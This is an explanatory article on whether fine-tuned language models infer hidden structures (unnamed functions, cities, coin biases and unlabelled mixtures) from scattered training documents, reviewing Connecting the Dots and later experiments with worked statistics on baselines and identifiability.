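# Which hidden structures language models fail to infer from scattered fine-tuning evidence

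## What counts as failing to infer a hidden structure?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The first and by far the largest stage of training, pretraining, uses a vast general corpus and gives the model most of the information it will ever contain about geography, arithmetic or the Python programming language. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller stage, in which someone collects some thousands of documents of one kind and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts those documents better. Companies fine-tune models to turn them into chatbots, and researchers also do it to find out what a model learns from text they control.

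Fine-tuning documents can together imply a fact that none of them states. For example, several thousand short documents might each give the distance from "City 50337" to a well-known city. None says where City 50337 is, but only the location of Paris fits all the distances. A person with a map could work this out in a few minutes. A language model trained to predict the distances can sometimes identify City 50337 later, with no distances in its prompt. Often it cannot, and researchers use the word "failure" for several different outcomes.

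### The definition, with one function worked through

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning and defined it formally. In the definition, the hidden fact or rule is a latent z in a set Z of possible latents. A training function φ_T produces the training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ from z, and an evaluation function φ_E produces the test questions Q from z. The model trains only on the documents and then answers the questions.

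Three conditions make this a test of inference. The model can do well on Q only if it has learned z from the documents. The questions differ in form from the documents and require skills from pretraining, such as knowing what people eat in Paris. No training document appears in the prompt when the model answers. "Out-of-context" refers to this last condition, which separates the ability from in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the model's weights don't change. "Inductive" refers to the need to pool many documents. The test also excludes chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes down before its answer.

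One of the paper's own training documents is a few lines of Python that import a function with the meaningless name "kwoats" and print kwoats(−75). The correct continuation is −19. What is kwoats? On this evidence it could add 56 to its input, or it could divide by 4 and round down. Now add a second document of the same kind, in which kwoats(10) comes out as 2. Adding 56 would have given 66, so that candidate is gone. A third, kwoats(41) = 10, again fits division by 4. Here z is the rule "divide by 4 and round down", φ_T picks an integer between −99 and 98 and wraps it in a small program, and φ_E writes questions like "What function does kwoats compute?" A question that asks for the latent outright is called a reflection question, and the authors never trained on one. Other questions use the latent without asking for it. If kwoats(n) = −19, what could n be? (Anything from −76 to −73 will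 do.)

In this example, the training range holds only 198 integers, and according to the paper, the model saw each input-output pair about 13 times. A lookup table with 198 rows would predict every training document perfectly without containing anything about division, so the training task doesn't strictly require the model to find the rule. The data also don't strictly determine the rule, since a function that divides by 4 up to 98 but gives an unrelated answer at 500 would generate the same documents. The data identify the rule only if the candidates are limited to those a sensible person would consider, such as short Python expressions.

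### Five tasks

The paper tests the ability on five tasks:

- Locations: the latent is the identity of an unnamed city, and the documents give its distance and direction from cities at least 2,000 km away.
- Coins: the latent is how strongly a coin favours heads or tails, and each document reports the result of a single flip.
- Functions: the latents are 19 simple arithmetic functions with random names, and a document shows the output of one of them for one input.
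- Mixture of Functions: the latent is a pair of functions with no names at all, and each document shows three inputs and outputs from one of the two.
- Parity Learning: the latents are eight variables, each 0 or 1, and a document says whether the sum of a handful of them is odd or even.

Functions has one exception to the rule against training on test material. The model was also trained on sums and compositions of eight of the functions, and then tested on whether it could combine the other eleven.

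Treutlein and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on all five tasks, GPT-4 on four because Functions was too expensive, and Meta's Llama 3 only on Parity Learning. These models date from 2023 and early 2024. They were already ageing when the work was presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, and their developers have long since replaced them. The results show where the question comes from, but not what a current model would fail to infer.

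### Why the authors cared

Treutlein and colleagues worried that deleting hazardous facts from training data might not keep a model from learning them. Suppose a developer wants a model to be ignorant of a hazardous fact about pathogens and deletes every statement of it from the training data. Indirect evidence may survive, for instance in descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedure, and the model may be able to piece the fact together from it. In the experiment, City 50337 stands in for the hazardous fact and the distances for the leftover hints. Treutlein and colleagues also worried about oversight, because knowledge acquired this way is never written down, so a human who reads the training data or the model's output may not notice it.

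This looks less hypothetical than it did in 2024, because most frontier laboratories now use at least basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Two groups have published experiments on training models from scratch on filtered text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents that a classifier judged harmful. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, so two thirds of the margin over guessing remained. That remainder could come from documents the classifier missed, from general science, or from inference across scattered hints, and the experiment could not separate these sources.

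O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filtered models scored low on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, and gained fairly little of that knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on the subject that had been filtered out. This is weak evidence that models do not reassemble missing knowledge, because the models were small and the filter may well have removed the hints along with the facts. It was designed to err on the side of removing too much, and it removed more than 8% of all pretraining documents.

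In this setting, a model's failure to infer the hidden structure is good news, but how good depends on whether the failure would still occur with a stronger model, more data or a different training method.

### What guessing would score

Judging whether a model failed or succeeded requires a baseline score. The obvious baseline is the same model before fine-tuning, but that model often refuses to say what the function "kwoats" computes, and a score near zero makes any fine-tuned model look good. A fine-tuned model might also give the same answer to every question. If it always answers "x + 14", it will be right about the one function that adds 14 without having learned anything about that function in particular.

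Treutlein and colleagues used a shuffled-prompt baseline for most of their tests. For the function that adds 14, for example, the score is the probability that the model answers "x + 14" when asked about that function by name. The baseline is the probability that it gives the same answer when asked about one of the other functions. A model that always answers "x + 14" scores 100% on this function, but its baseline is also 100%, so the score is not evidence that it inferred the function.

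Suppose the model is purely guessing, so it ignores the name in the question and always gives one of the 19 correct definitions, choosing definition g with probability p(g). Then the score and the baseline for g are both p(g). These probabilities sum to 1, so their average over the 19 functions is 1/19, or about 5.3%, no matter which definitions the model prefers. If half of its answers are irrelevant, the probabilities sum to 1/2 and the average drops to 1/38. The paper acknowledges that irrelevant replies make the baseline easier to beat in this way. It also doesn't use this baseline everywhere. For the multiple-choice questions in Locations, for instance, it uses the untrained model as the baseline, since that model is less likely to refuse when it only has to pick a letter.

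### Four outcomes that all go by the name of failure

Why might a fine-tuned model do badly on kwoats, the earlier function that divides by 4 and rounds down?

A model may never have fitted the training task. For example, it wrongly answers 7 when asked for kwoats(41), an input well inside the training range. This error is little evidence about the model's ability to infer, because the model did not learn the data it was supposed to infer from. In a milder case, from the Coins task, the fine-tuned models put the chance of heads above 0.9 for a coin that came up heads 80% of the time in the data, so their estimate was already wrong before they were asked to describe the coin.

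A model may also fit the training range and fail outside it, as a lookup table would, giving 10 for kwoats(41) and nonsense for kwoats(150). New test documents from the training range can't reveal this, because the model has already seen nearly all the pairs, so the paper also tested inputs out to about 199 in both directions. But an error outside the training range may not mean the model failed to infer the structure, since in Locations a model could infer the right city and still give the wrong distance. The models' distance estimates there got worse for cities closer than 2,000 km, and the paper suggests they may have had trouble producing distances of a size that never occurred in training.

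A model may also extend the rule correctly, answering 37 for kwoats(150), yet give no useful answer when asked what kwoats does. Some replies in the Functions task were just the text that Python displays for a function object, including a memory address. Treutlein and colleagues attributed these replies to certain random names, such as those beginning with "py", which may have led the model to misread the question. They also point out that a model can use a latent, for example to run a function backwards, without ever stating it. This is a problem for censorship, because a developer who asked only reflection questions would conclude that the knowledge was absent.

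Finally, the model may state the wrong latent. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The paper attributes this to a pretraining bias towards famous cities, so a familiar answer overrode the evidence. For a function that adds 5, the model often answered x + 2, x + 1 or x + 3, which have the right operation but the wrong constant. Another of the paper's reflection questions asks only whether a function belongs to the class of additions, subtractions and so on. An answer of x + 2 would count as correct there, so the same run can pass one reflection question about a function and fail another.

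A single percentage hides most of the differences between failures. The usual score is the probability of the correct answer, so "x + 2", "7x" and a memory address all count as zero for the function that adds 5. The score for open-ended answers in Locations is instead the percentage correct after excluding refusals, so a model that refused 90 times out of 100 and correctly said "Paris" the other ten times would get a perfect score.

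### Above baseline, or reliable?

Suppose a model gives the right definition of a function 20% of the time, against a baseline of 5.3%. With enough samples, chance can't explain the difference, so the model has learned something about the function from its training documents. This shows that language models can make this kind of inference at all, but the model is still wrong 80% of the time.

Treutlein and colleagues mainly asked whether models beat the baseline, rather than whether they reliably gave the right answer. Their abstract says the ability succeeds "in a range of cases" but is unreliable. In Coins, the two standards give opposite results. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favoured 0.8, but those trained on a 0.8 coin favoured it more strongly, which was enough to lift the average above the baseline. This counts as success by the first standard but not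 by the second, because every model trained on a 0.7 coin gave the wrong answer.

Later work tends to cite the result without its qualification. For example, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites the Functions experiment as showing that models fine-tuned on inputs and outputs can describe the function in natural language. This is true of most of the simple functions in the task, but the statement omits that the model failed on some functions.

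"Above baseline" means that the model's average score over runs is higher than the baseline average, and both averages have confidence intervals. Nobody has set a comparable threshold for "reliable", but it can fairly be read to mean that the model gives the right answer most of the time, for most latents of a given kind, in most fine-tuning runs, and when someone rewords the question. Much of the 2024 evidence falls short of this demanding standard. But a developer who counts on a model not to reassemble a deleted fact needs it to fail reliably, so for that purpose a score even a little above baseline is a bad sign.

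## Which named facts and rules do models miss?

In three of the tasks in *Connecting the Dots* (Functions, Locations and Coins), each latent has a name that appears in the documents: "kwoats" for a function, "City 50337" for a city, "KLS" for a coin. A name should make the latent easier to learn, because the model can link everything it learns to that name, and questions can then refer to the latent directly. GPT-3.5 still missed many of these latents, and lack of data was not the reason.

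### Functions

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times on the Functions task, each time with new six-letter names for the 19 functions. A run used 96,000 short Python documents. About half of them showed the output of one function for one input, and the other half showed combinations of eight of the functions:

- Plain examples only: x, x + 5, x − 1, −x, 3x, x/3 rounded down, the remainder when 2 divides x, 1.5x, 1.75x, and two yes-or-no functions (is x at least 3, and is x even).
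- Plain examples and combinations: x + 14, x − 11, 4x, x/4 rounded down, the remainder when 3 divides x, 3x + 2, −5x + 3, and the larger of x and −2.

The 48,000 documents of plain examples covered 19 functions, so each function had about 2,500. By a rough count, each of the eight functions also appeared in 9,500 combination documents.

For the main reflection question, the model had to define the function in Python. Its code was then run and the outputs compared with those of the true function, so correct definitions pass even if they are worded unusually, such as "x + x + x" for 3x.

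GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but it struggled with affine functions, which multiply the input by one number and then add another. The set has two, 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, and both appeared in combinations. So although the model was fine-tuned on almost five times as many documents about 3x + 2 as about x − 1, it did worse on 3x + 2.

Affine functions may score lower partly because their definitions contain two numbers, and an answer with either one wrong scores zero. If a model got each number right 65% of the time, independently, it would get both right only 42% of the time. Affine functions would then score lower even if each number were no harder to infer than the one in x − 1. The two numbers weren't scored separately, so the results don't show whether this explanation is correct.

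GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but x + 5 almost never, although both are among the easiest functions. Neither function appeared in combinations, so the model had the same amount and kind of data for both. Its usual answers for x + 5, such as x + 2, had the right operation but the wrong number. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain why the model did better on x − 1. They list possible causes including the pretraining data, how the model splits text into tokens, interference from the other functions in the run, unlucky function names, and noise.

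The model may also have succeeded with x − 1 through a lucky guess. It may have learned only that the function subtracts something small, then guessed 1 because computer programs presumably subtract 1 far more often than any other number. If it learned equally little about x + 5, only that the function adds something small, it would guess x + 1 or x + 2 and be wrong. This is speculation, but the shuffled-prompt baseline can't rule it out, since only one of the 18 other functions in the comparison is a subtraction.

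A separate experiment gives better evidence that GPT-3.5 can learn an exact number. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the model succeeded only because it had seen such simple functions many times in pretraining. They replaced the 19 functions with 20 additions and subtractions, most with large constants, and drew the inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. The model could define functions like x + 883, and luck is not a plausible explanation because a model would not answer 883 by default.

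The plain examples also could not give the model a complete lookup table for any function. With the same number of documents, each function had about 2,400 plain examples spread over almost 4,000 possible inputs. Some inputs were repeated, so the examples left out more than half of the inputs for any one function, unlike in the original experiment.

If unfamiliar constants were the obstacle, 883 should be harder to learn than 5, so rarity doesn't explain the failure on x + 5. The comparison is imperfect because x + 883, unlike x + 5, appeared in combinations, and because every function in this experiment was an addition or a subtraction, so the model only had to find the number. The narrower choice of operations seems the more serious difference, since the combination documents did little for 3x + 2.

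GPT-3.5 did worse at combining functions than at defining them. Treutlein and colleagues tested combinations of the functions that had appeared only in plain examples, excluding the two yes-or-no functions. For example, if one function triples its input and the next subtracts 1, the model has to answer 20 for an input of 7 without writing down the intermediate 21. To make this easier, they kept the inputs between −15 and 14. They also gave the model practice by including combinations of the other eight functions in the training data, because the task was otherwise too hard. Even with this help, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting two outputs.

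The difference between 6 and 20 may come from whether the two computations can run in parallel. A network can compute two outputs at the same time and then add them. To compose two functions, it has to finish the first before starting the second, and without written reasoning it has to fit both steps into a single pass through its layers.

The arithmetic itself probably isn't the obstacle. In a test of in-context learning, a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 was given up to 200 plain examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on the Functions questions overall, but better on composition. So the model could compose functions to some extent when it had examples of them in view, and had more trouble with functions it had learned in fine-tuning.

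### Locations

The hidden cities in the Locations task were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues again fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with 5,045 documents per city in each run. Almost all of these documents compared the hidden city with one of 500 known cities. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure from pretraining.

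Even errors this large mostly cancel out over many documents. If they are independent and the known cities lie in all directions, 500 such distances are enough to locate the hidden city to within about 10 km, which is easily precise enough to tell Paris from Lyon or Marseille.

GPT-3.5 inferred much less from the documents. It named the right city 56% of the time when asked what the code name stood for. On questions about local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random choice among the five options. It learned the compass directions perfectly, but its distances to far-off cities that were not in the training data were wrong by 283 km on average.

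The 56% also overstates how well the models identify cities in general, because the authors deliberately chose famous ones after fine-tuned models had mistaken Ankara for Istanbul. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. The authors mention these failures only to explain their choice of cities, and don't report how many runs they tried or how often the error occurred. Ankara is a national capital with more than five million inhabitants, so the failures weren't limited to obscure cities. Its only disadvantage here is that Istanbul is more famous.

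Fame may also have helped with some of the questions that the models answered well. In one multiple-choice question, the options for the hidden city were Paris, Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon and Nice. A model that had learned only that the city is in France could get this right by picking the most famous option. The untrained model's scores served as the baseline, which corrects for a general preference for Paris but not for a model that has inferred the country and guesses the city.

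Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows when a pretraining bias towards famous cities can outweigh thousands of documents. It starts with the odds between two candidates before any evidence. For each new document, it multiplies those odds by how much more probable the document is under one candidate than under the other.

In this illustration with invented numbers, the odds before fine-tuning are 99 to 1 in favour of Istanbul, and each document is 1.4 times as probable if the city is Ankara as if it is Istanbul. After five documents, the odds are still 18 to 1 for Istanbul, because the evidence has shifted them by a factor of only about 5.4 (1.4⁵). After ten, they are 3.4 to 1 for Istanbul. Ankara becomes more likely at the fourteenth document, and after 30 the odds are more than 200 to 1 in its favour.

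A strong prior can outweigh ten documents, but not 5,000 unless each one provides almost no evidence. An ideal Bayesian reasoner with this data would have named Ankara. Fine-tuning differs from ideal Bayesian reasoning because it changes the weights only in ways that improve the model's predictions, and in this case they may have had little room to improve.

Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart. If a model treats the hidden city as Istanbul when it is really Ankara, its predicted distance to a far-off city will be wrong by 0 to 350 km, depending on the direction, and typically by 220 to 250 km. The typical error is smaller than the 283 km by which GPT-3.5 missed for the five famous cities. It could be hard to distinguish from the model's other errors, and correcting it would not have improved the training score much.

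This can't be the whole explanation, because adding distances to nearby Turkish cities didn't eliminate the error. For a town 100 km from Ankara, an error of 350 km is impossible to miss. But the paper doesn't report how many of these distances were added, and a few among thousands of others might have had little effect.

### Coins

In the Coins task the latent is a probability, so no single document comes close to determining it. Each run had four coins: two fair, one that favoured heads, and one that favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in half of the 24 GPT-3.5 runs and 80% in the other half. Each document reported one flip in one of 15 formats. In one format, a program prints "success" if the flip matches a bet and "fail" if it doesn't.

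A single flip is very weak evidence of whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, since heads is only 1.14 times as probable from the 0.8 coin. The sensible method is to flip the coin n times and answer 0.8 if the number of heads is above some threshold. On average, a 0.7 coin gives 0.7n heads and a 0.8 coin gives 0.8n, a gap of 0.1n. The standard deviation of the count is √(n × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.458√n, for the 0.7 coin and 0.4√n for the 0.8 coin. More flips make the coins easier to separate because the gap grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviations grow only in proportion to √n.

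To be right 90% of the time for either coin, the threshold has to lie 1.28 standard deviations from both averages, because a normal distribution has 10% of its mass beyond that point. The gap therefore has to satisfy

0.1n = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) × √n

which gives √n ≈ 11 and n ≈ 121. Treutlein and colleagues computed the probabilities numerically and got 122. For 95% accuracy they got 200.

The models had far more data than this. Each coin had 1,500 documents, and the training went through all of them four times. The proportions were also set by hand, so a 0.8 coin landed on its favoured side in exactly four fifths of the documents. Even if the 1,500 flips had been random, the counting method would have given the wrong answer only a few times in a million.

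The models nonetheless failed to give the right number. When asked whether a coin flipped 100 times was more likely to have landed heads 70 times or 80 times, every model preferred 80. The strength of this preference varied, and it was enough to correctly sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 runs into those trained on 0.7 and those trained on 0.8. This is far better than chance, so fine-tuning had left some trace of the right number in the models. But a user with only one of these models would have no other preference to compare its preference with, and would just get the answer 80.

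The model did little better on a more open question, which required it to write a Python class for the coin, including its probability of heads. Any value within 0.1 of the true probability counted as correct. The scores were above the baseline but low.

These answers make more sense in light of what the models had learned about the flips themselves. They put the chance of heads at about 97% for a 0.8 coin and at about 82% for a 0.7 coin. If a model puts a 0.7 coin at 82%, then "80 times" is the better of the two answers on offer. (When the authors rescored the answers against these learned values, the results were inconclusive.)

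Measured by cross-entropy, the fine-tuned models' estimate of 97% for the 0.8 coin is slightly worse than the 50% guess of a model that had learned nothing about the coin. Fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the average penalty is 0.50 for a prediction of 80%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.73 for 97%. The penalty for 97% is high because tails still comes up one time in five, and the prediction gives it a probability of only 3%.

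Treutlein and colleagues say they don't know why this happened, but they offer two guesses. The first is mode collapse. OpenAI had trained its chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, and models trained this way tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer. The second guess is that OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure the researchers didn't see, may include some adjustment that helps in typical uses but does harm in this one.

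*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) offers some evidence for mode collapse. It reports that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, narrows a model's spread of answers too much. It attributes mode collapse to ordinary supervised fine-tuning as well as to training with rewards, so human feedback may not be needed to cause it.

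But a habit left over from earlier training should fade during fine-tuning, since every unexpected tails pushes the estimate back towards 80%. The high penalty at 97% suggests that something prevented this correction, so a hidden step is hard to dismiss. Researchers could test both guesses on a model with public weights, where they control every step of the training.

In the Coins task, the models exaggerated tails as much as heads, so a general preference for heads did not cause the exaggeration. They put the chance of heads at about 3% for a coin whose true chance was 20%, and at about 17% for one whose true chance was 30%. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) did find that language models prefer heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Pretraining also outweighed the evidence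 there, although the evidence was in the prompt and no fine-tuning took place.

GPT-3.5 also failed to tell whether a coin is biased at all, which looks like a much easier question. It did no better than a model that gives the same answer for fair and biased coins. Yet it beat the baseline when asked which side a coin favours, or whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads. GPT-4 did well on both kinds of question. GPT-3.5's results are odd, because a coin can't favour heads without being biased. Perhaps the model had linked each coin's name to heads or tails, which is enough to pick a side, but hadn't taken the further step of inferring a property of the coin from the flips.

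### Later experiments on other models

Few researchers have returned to these tasks. Owain Evans, who had the original idea for *Connecting the Dots*, lists only four papers on inductive out-of-context reasoning in his reading list, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), and one of them is *Connecting the Dots* itself. Of the other three, only *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reruns Functions and Locations, and it doesn't cover Coins.

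The rerun used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with public weights, and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The model's scores on both tasks were negligible when matrices were added to every layer. When they were added to only one layer, the model succeeded on 3x + 2, with the best results at layer 2, but its scores on Tokyo were non-trivial only at layers 14 to 16.

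Gemma learned the function 3x + 2, one of the two affine functions that GPT-3.5 struggled with, so affine functions are not out of reach for language models in general. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because Gemma's answer counted as correct if the right token was its top choice, while GPT-3.5 had to write a full definition. Within the Gemma experiment, though, the same model succeeded or failed at the same task depending on which layers the authors trained, so at least in this case the failure came from the training method and not from a limit of the model. The authors suggest that training a single layer works better because it avoids overfitting, in which a model fits its training documents too closely to do well on anything else.

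*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a new task, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The task had 100 invented agents with names like Macbeth and Thor, and each agent made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The latents were exact quantities, as in Coins. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models trained on 50 choices per agent and never saw the weights.

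After fine-tuning, the models made new choices for each agent. The weights estimated statistically from these choices correlated with the agents' true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well. When asked to report the weights they were using, the models gave answers that correlated with the estimated weights at only 0.54 and 0.50. The same models scored 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning, so the reports did reflect some of what the models had learned from the choices.

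A correlation of 0.54 means the model's reports are not very precise. If the weights followed a bell curve, the model would correctly report whether Macbeth likes or dislikes high ceilings about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. The real agreement is probably somewhat better, because estimating the weights from only 50 new choices per agent introduces errors that lower the correlation.

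## What happens when the hidden structure has no name?

A name like "kwoats" gives the model something to link its knowledge to and also shows that there is a single function to learn. Treutlein and colleagues designed the Mixture of Functions task to test whether a model can infer a latent without this help. In this task, the functions have no names, and two of them produce the documents. GPT-3.5 learned to predict these documents almost perfectly, but did poorly when asked which two functions had produced them.

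### The documents

Each fine-tuning run used two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2 (the remainder when x is divided by 2) and x/2 rounded down. Each of the ten possible pairs had two GPT-3.5 runs and one GPT-4 run, for totals of 20 and 10.

A run had 6,000 documents. For each one, a program picked one of the two functions at random and applied it to three inputs between −99 and 98. These are two documents from a run whose hidden functions were x − 1 and 3x:

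| Function (not in the document) | Instruction | Inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | "Map the input to the output." | 76 → 75, 45 → 44, −19 → −20 |
| 3x | "Map the input to the output." | −26 → −78, −96 → −288, 93 → 279 |

The instruction came in four wordings, none of which reveals that there is a set of functions to choose from. Half of the documents have the numbers as "x = 76" and "y = 75", and the other half have only the bare numbers. This made it possible to leave out "x =" and "y =" in some later questions, in case the model had stored its knowledge of the functions in those symbols.

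A shortage of data can't explain the poor results, because each function had about 9,000 input-output pairs in a run, compared with about 2,500 plain examples per function in the Functions task.

### Scoring a prediction with two right answers

The model trained on all three outputs in each document, and the first is impossible to predict with certainty. If the hidden functions are x − 1 and 3x and the input is 10, the first output is 9 half the time and 30 the other half, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 50%.

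To measure how close a model comes, the paper uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common, and the score is 1 minus the distance, averaged over prompts. Suppose a model gives 9 and 30 a probability of 45% each and spreads the remaining 10% over other numbers. The distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.10, so the score is 0.90. A model that had learned only x − 1 would always answer 9. Its distance would be ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so its score would also be 0.5.

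The reported scores use a shortcut based on 256 sampled answers per prompt. It measures the share p of answers that match one of the two correct outputs, chosen at random, and computes 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. This agrees with the definition only if neither correct output gets more than half of the answers. For a model that splits its answers 70 to 30, the definition gives 0.8 and the shortcut gives 0.6. The shortcut never gives a higher score than the definition, so it can't have inflated the models' results. Sampling noise lowers the score slightly more, and by a rough calculation even a perfect model would get about 0.95.

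The second and third outputs are much easier to predict because the first pair usually identifies the function. After 10 → 9, only x − 1 fits, so an input of 7 must give 6, and the score is the probability the model assigns to 6. A model could do this through ordinary in-context learning, by continuing the pattern in the prompt, without having learned anything about the functions from fine-tuning. Only the first output requires the model to have stored something about both functions in its weights.

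### What the models could say about the functions

The reflection questions listed all five functions and asked the model to choose every one that the task could have used. The options were written as Python code, English descriptions, or types of operation such as "Addition". Each question followed a sample document with its outputs blanked out, which helped the models answer. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the letters of the two right functions and no others.

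This test is strict, so a model can know quite a lot about the functions and still score low. A model that picks one of the ten possible pairs at random is right 10% of the time. A model that is certain of one function and guesses the other is right 25% of the time. If a model judged each of the five functions separately with 80% accuracy, it would get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

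The test is easier than its counterpart in the Functions task in one respect. Only one option is an addition, so a model could pick x + 5 without knowing that the constant is 5. GPT-3.5 almost never got the constant right when it had to write the definition itself.

GPT-3.5 scored poorly on the reflection questions, but above the baseline. The baseline was how often, on average, the models chose any given pair of functions, which is 10% for a model that always names exactly two.

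The authors also asked three kinds of question that don't require a description of the functions.

For example, one question was how many functions the task could have chosen from, with options from one to five. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning gave the correct answer, two, a probability of roughly 20%, the same as random choice, and the fine-tuned models did better. But every run had exactly two functions, so the results don't show that a model trained on three would have answered "three". Fine-tuning might have made "two" more likely for some unrelated reason, and a few runs with one or three functions would have ruled this out.

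Another question gave a single input and asked for the largest or smallest possible output. If the functions are x + 5 and x/2 rounded down, an input of 19 can give 24 or 9, so the largest output is 24. According to the paper, the models could answer such questions. But a model that ignored the question and produced an output the way it did in training would still answer 24 half the time, so only a score above 50% would show that the model had taken both functions into account.

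In a third question, the model had to pick all the values the output could take. For an input of 19, the options were 18, 57, 9, 24 and 1, one from each of the five functions, and exactly two were correct. A random pair again has a one in ten chance of being right. To answer, the model only needs to know the two answers it learned to give in training, not how to describe a function.

### What the documents can reveal

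If the documents didn't contain the answer, poor scores would not be evidence that the model had failed to infer it. *Connecting the Dots* doesn't analyse whether a mixture is identifiable, but readers can derive this from the task's design.

In a simpler version, each document has only one input-output pair, and the hidden functions are x − 1 and 3x. Another, stranger pair consists of rule A, which gives 3x for even inputs and x − 1 for odd inputs, and rule B, which does the reverse. With either pair, an input of 10 gives 9 or 30 with equal probability, and an input of 7 gives 6 or 21 with equal probability. Each possible document therefore has the same probability under both pairs, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

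Swapping the outputs of x − 1 and 3x on any subset of the 198 inputs, not just the even ones, gives a pair of rules that fits the data equally well. There are 2¹⁹⁷ such pairs (about 2 × 10⁵⁹). A single rule that chooses randomly between x − 1 and 3x each time would also fit, so the data don't determine the number of rules. A person would still answer "x − 1 and 3x" because the alternatives are much more complicated, but that preference for simple rules doesn't come from the data.

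(The swap goes undetected only because the two functions are equally common. If x − 1 produced 70% of the documents, swapping the functions on even inputs would make 3x more common there, and this would be visible in the data.)

Two pairs per document are enough to rule out the swap. A document with inputs 10 and 7 has outputs 9 and 6 if it comes from x − 1, or 30 and 21 if it comes from 3x. Rule A would give 30 and 6, and rule B would give 9 and 21. Neither combination occurs in the real data. The same argument rules out every swap that affects some inputs but not others, because a document with one input of each kind would show a mismatch. It also rules out the single random rule, which would mix the two functions within a document.

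The real task had three pairs per document, which makes the evidence overwhelming. About 4,500 of the 6,000 documents, or three quarters, contain both even and odd inputs and so contradict rules A and B. The hardest swap to detect affects only one input, such as 10, but about 90 documents still contradict it.

Suppose each document contains flips from one of two coins, and we don't know either coin's bias or the share of documents from each coin. From documents with a single flip, we can learn only the overall proportion of heads. With two flips per document, we can also learn how often both are heads, and with three, how often all three are. We therefore need three flips per document to determine the three unknowns. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved the general result for any kind of data. A mixture of m components is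 always identifiable from groups of 2m − 1 observations, and some mixtures are not identifiable from smaller groups. "Identifiable" means that no other mixture with m or fewer components would produce the same data.

For two functions, 2m − 1 is 3, exactly the number of pairs in each document. But *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) cites a proof that two observations per group are enough if the components are "jointly irreducible". This holds whenever each component can produce something the others can't, as x − 1 and 3x do for every input.

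So the documents identify the two functions, at least for inputs in the training range. That would not be true of an unnamed version of the Coins task with one flip per document. If half the flips came from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time, the data would look exactly like flips of one fair coin. Even a stronger model could not infer the two coins from this data, so failing to infer them would not be a mistake.

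Although the documents identify the functions, the training task may give the model little reason to separate them properly. All 2¹⁹⁷ pairs of rules predict the first output equally well. Only the second and third outputs distinguish the pairs, and the model can probably predict many of these outputs by continuing the pattern in the prompt. So a model could score almost perfectly on the training task with only a vague record of what the two functions are.

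### Unlabelled mixtures in later experiments

Newer models have also learned from unlabelled mixtures, though mostly in experiments about behaviour rather than arithmetic. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French, using prompts that didn't specify a language. On unrelated prompts, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, roughly matching the even split in its training data. The first output in Mixture of Functions similarly requires the model to divide its probability between two rules.

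Labeling only half of the data changed the result. When Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples and left it out at test time, the model reliably answered in French. When they instead added a similar instruction to the French examples, it answered in Spanish. The model seems to have learned to associate the labeled language with the instruction and to use the other language by default.

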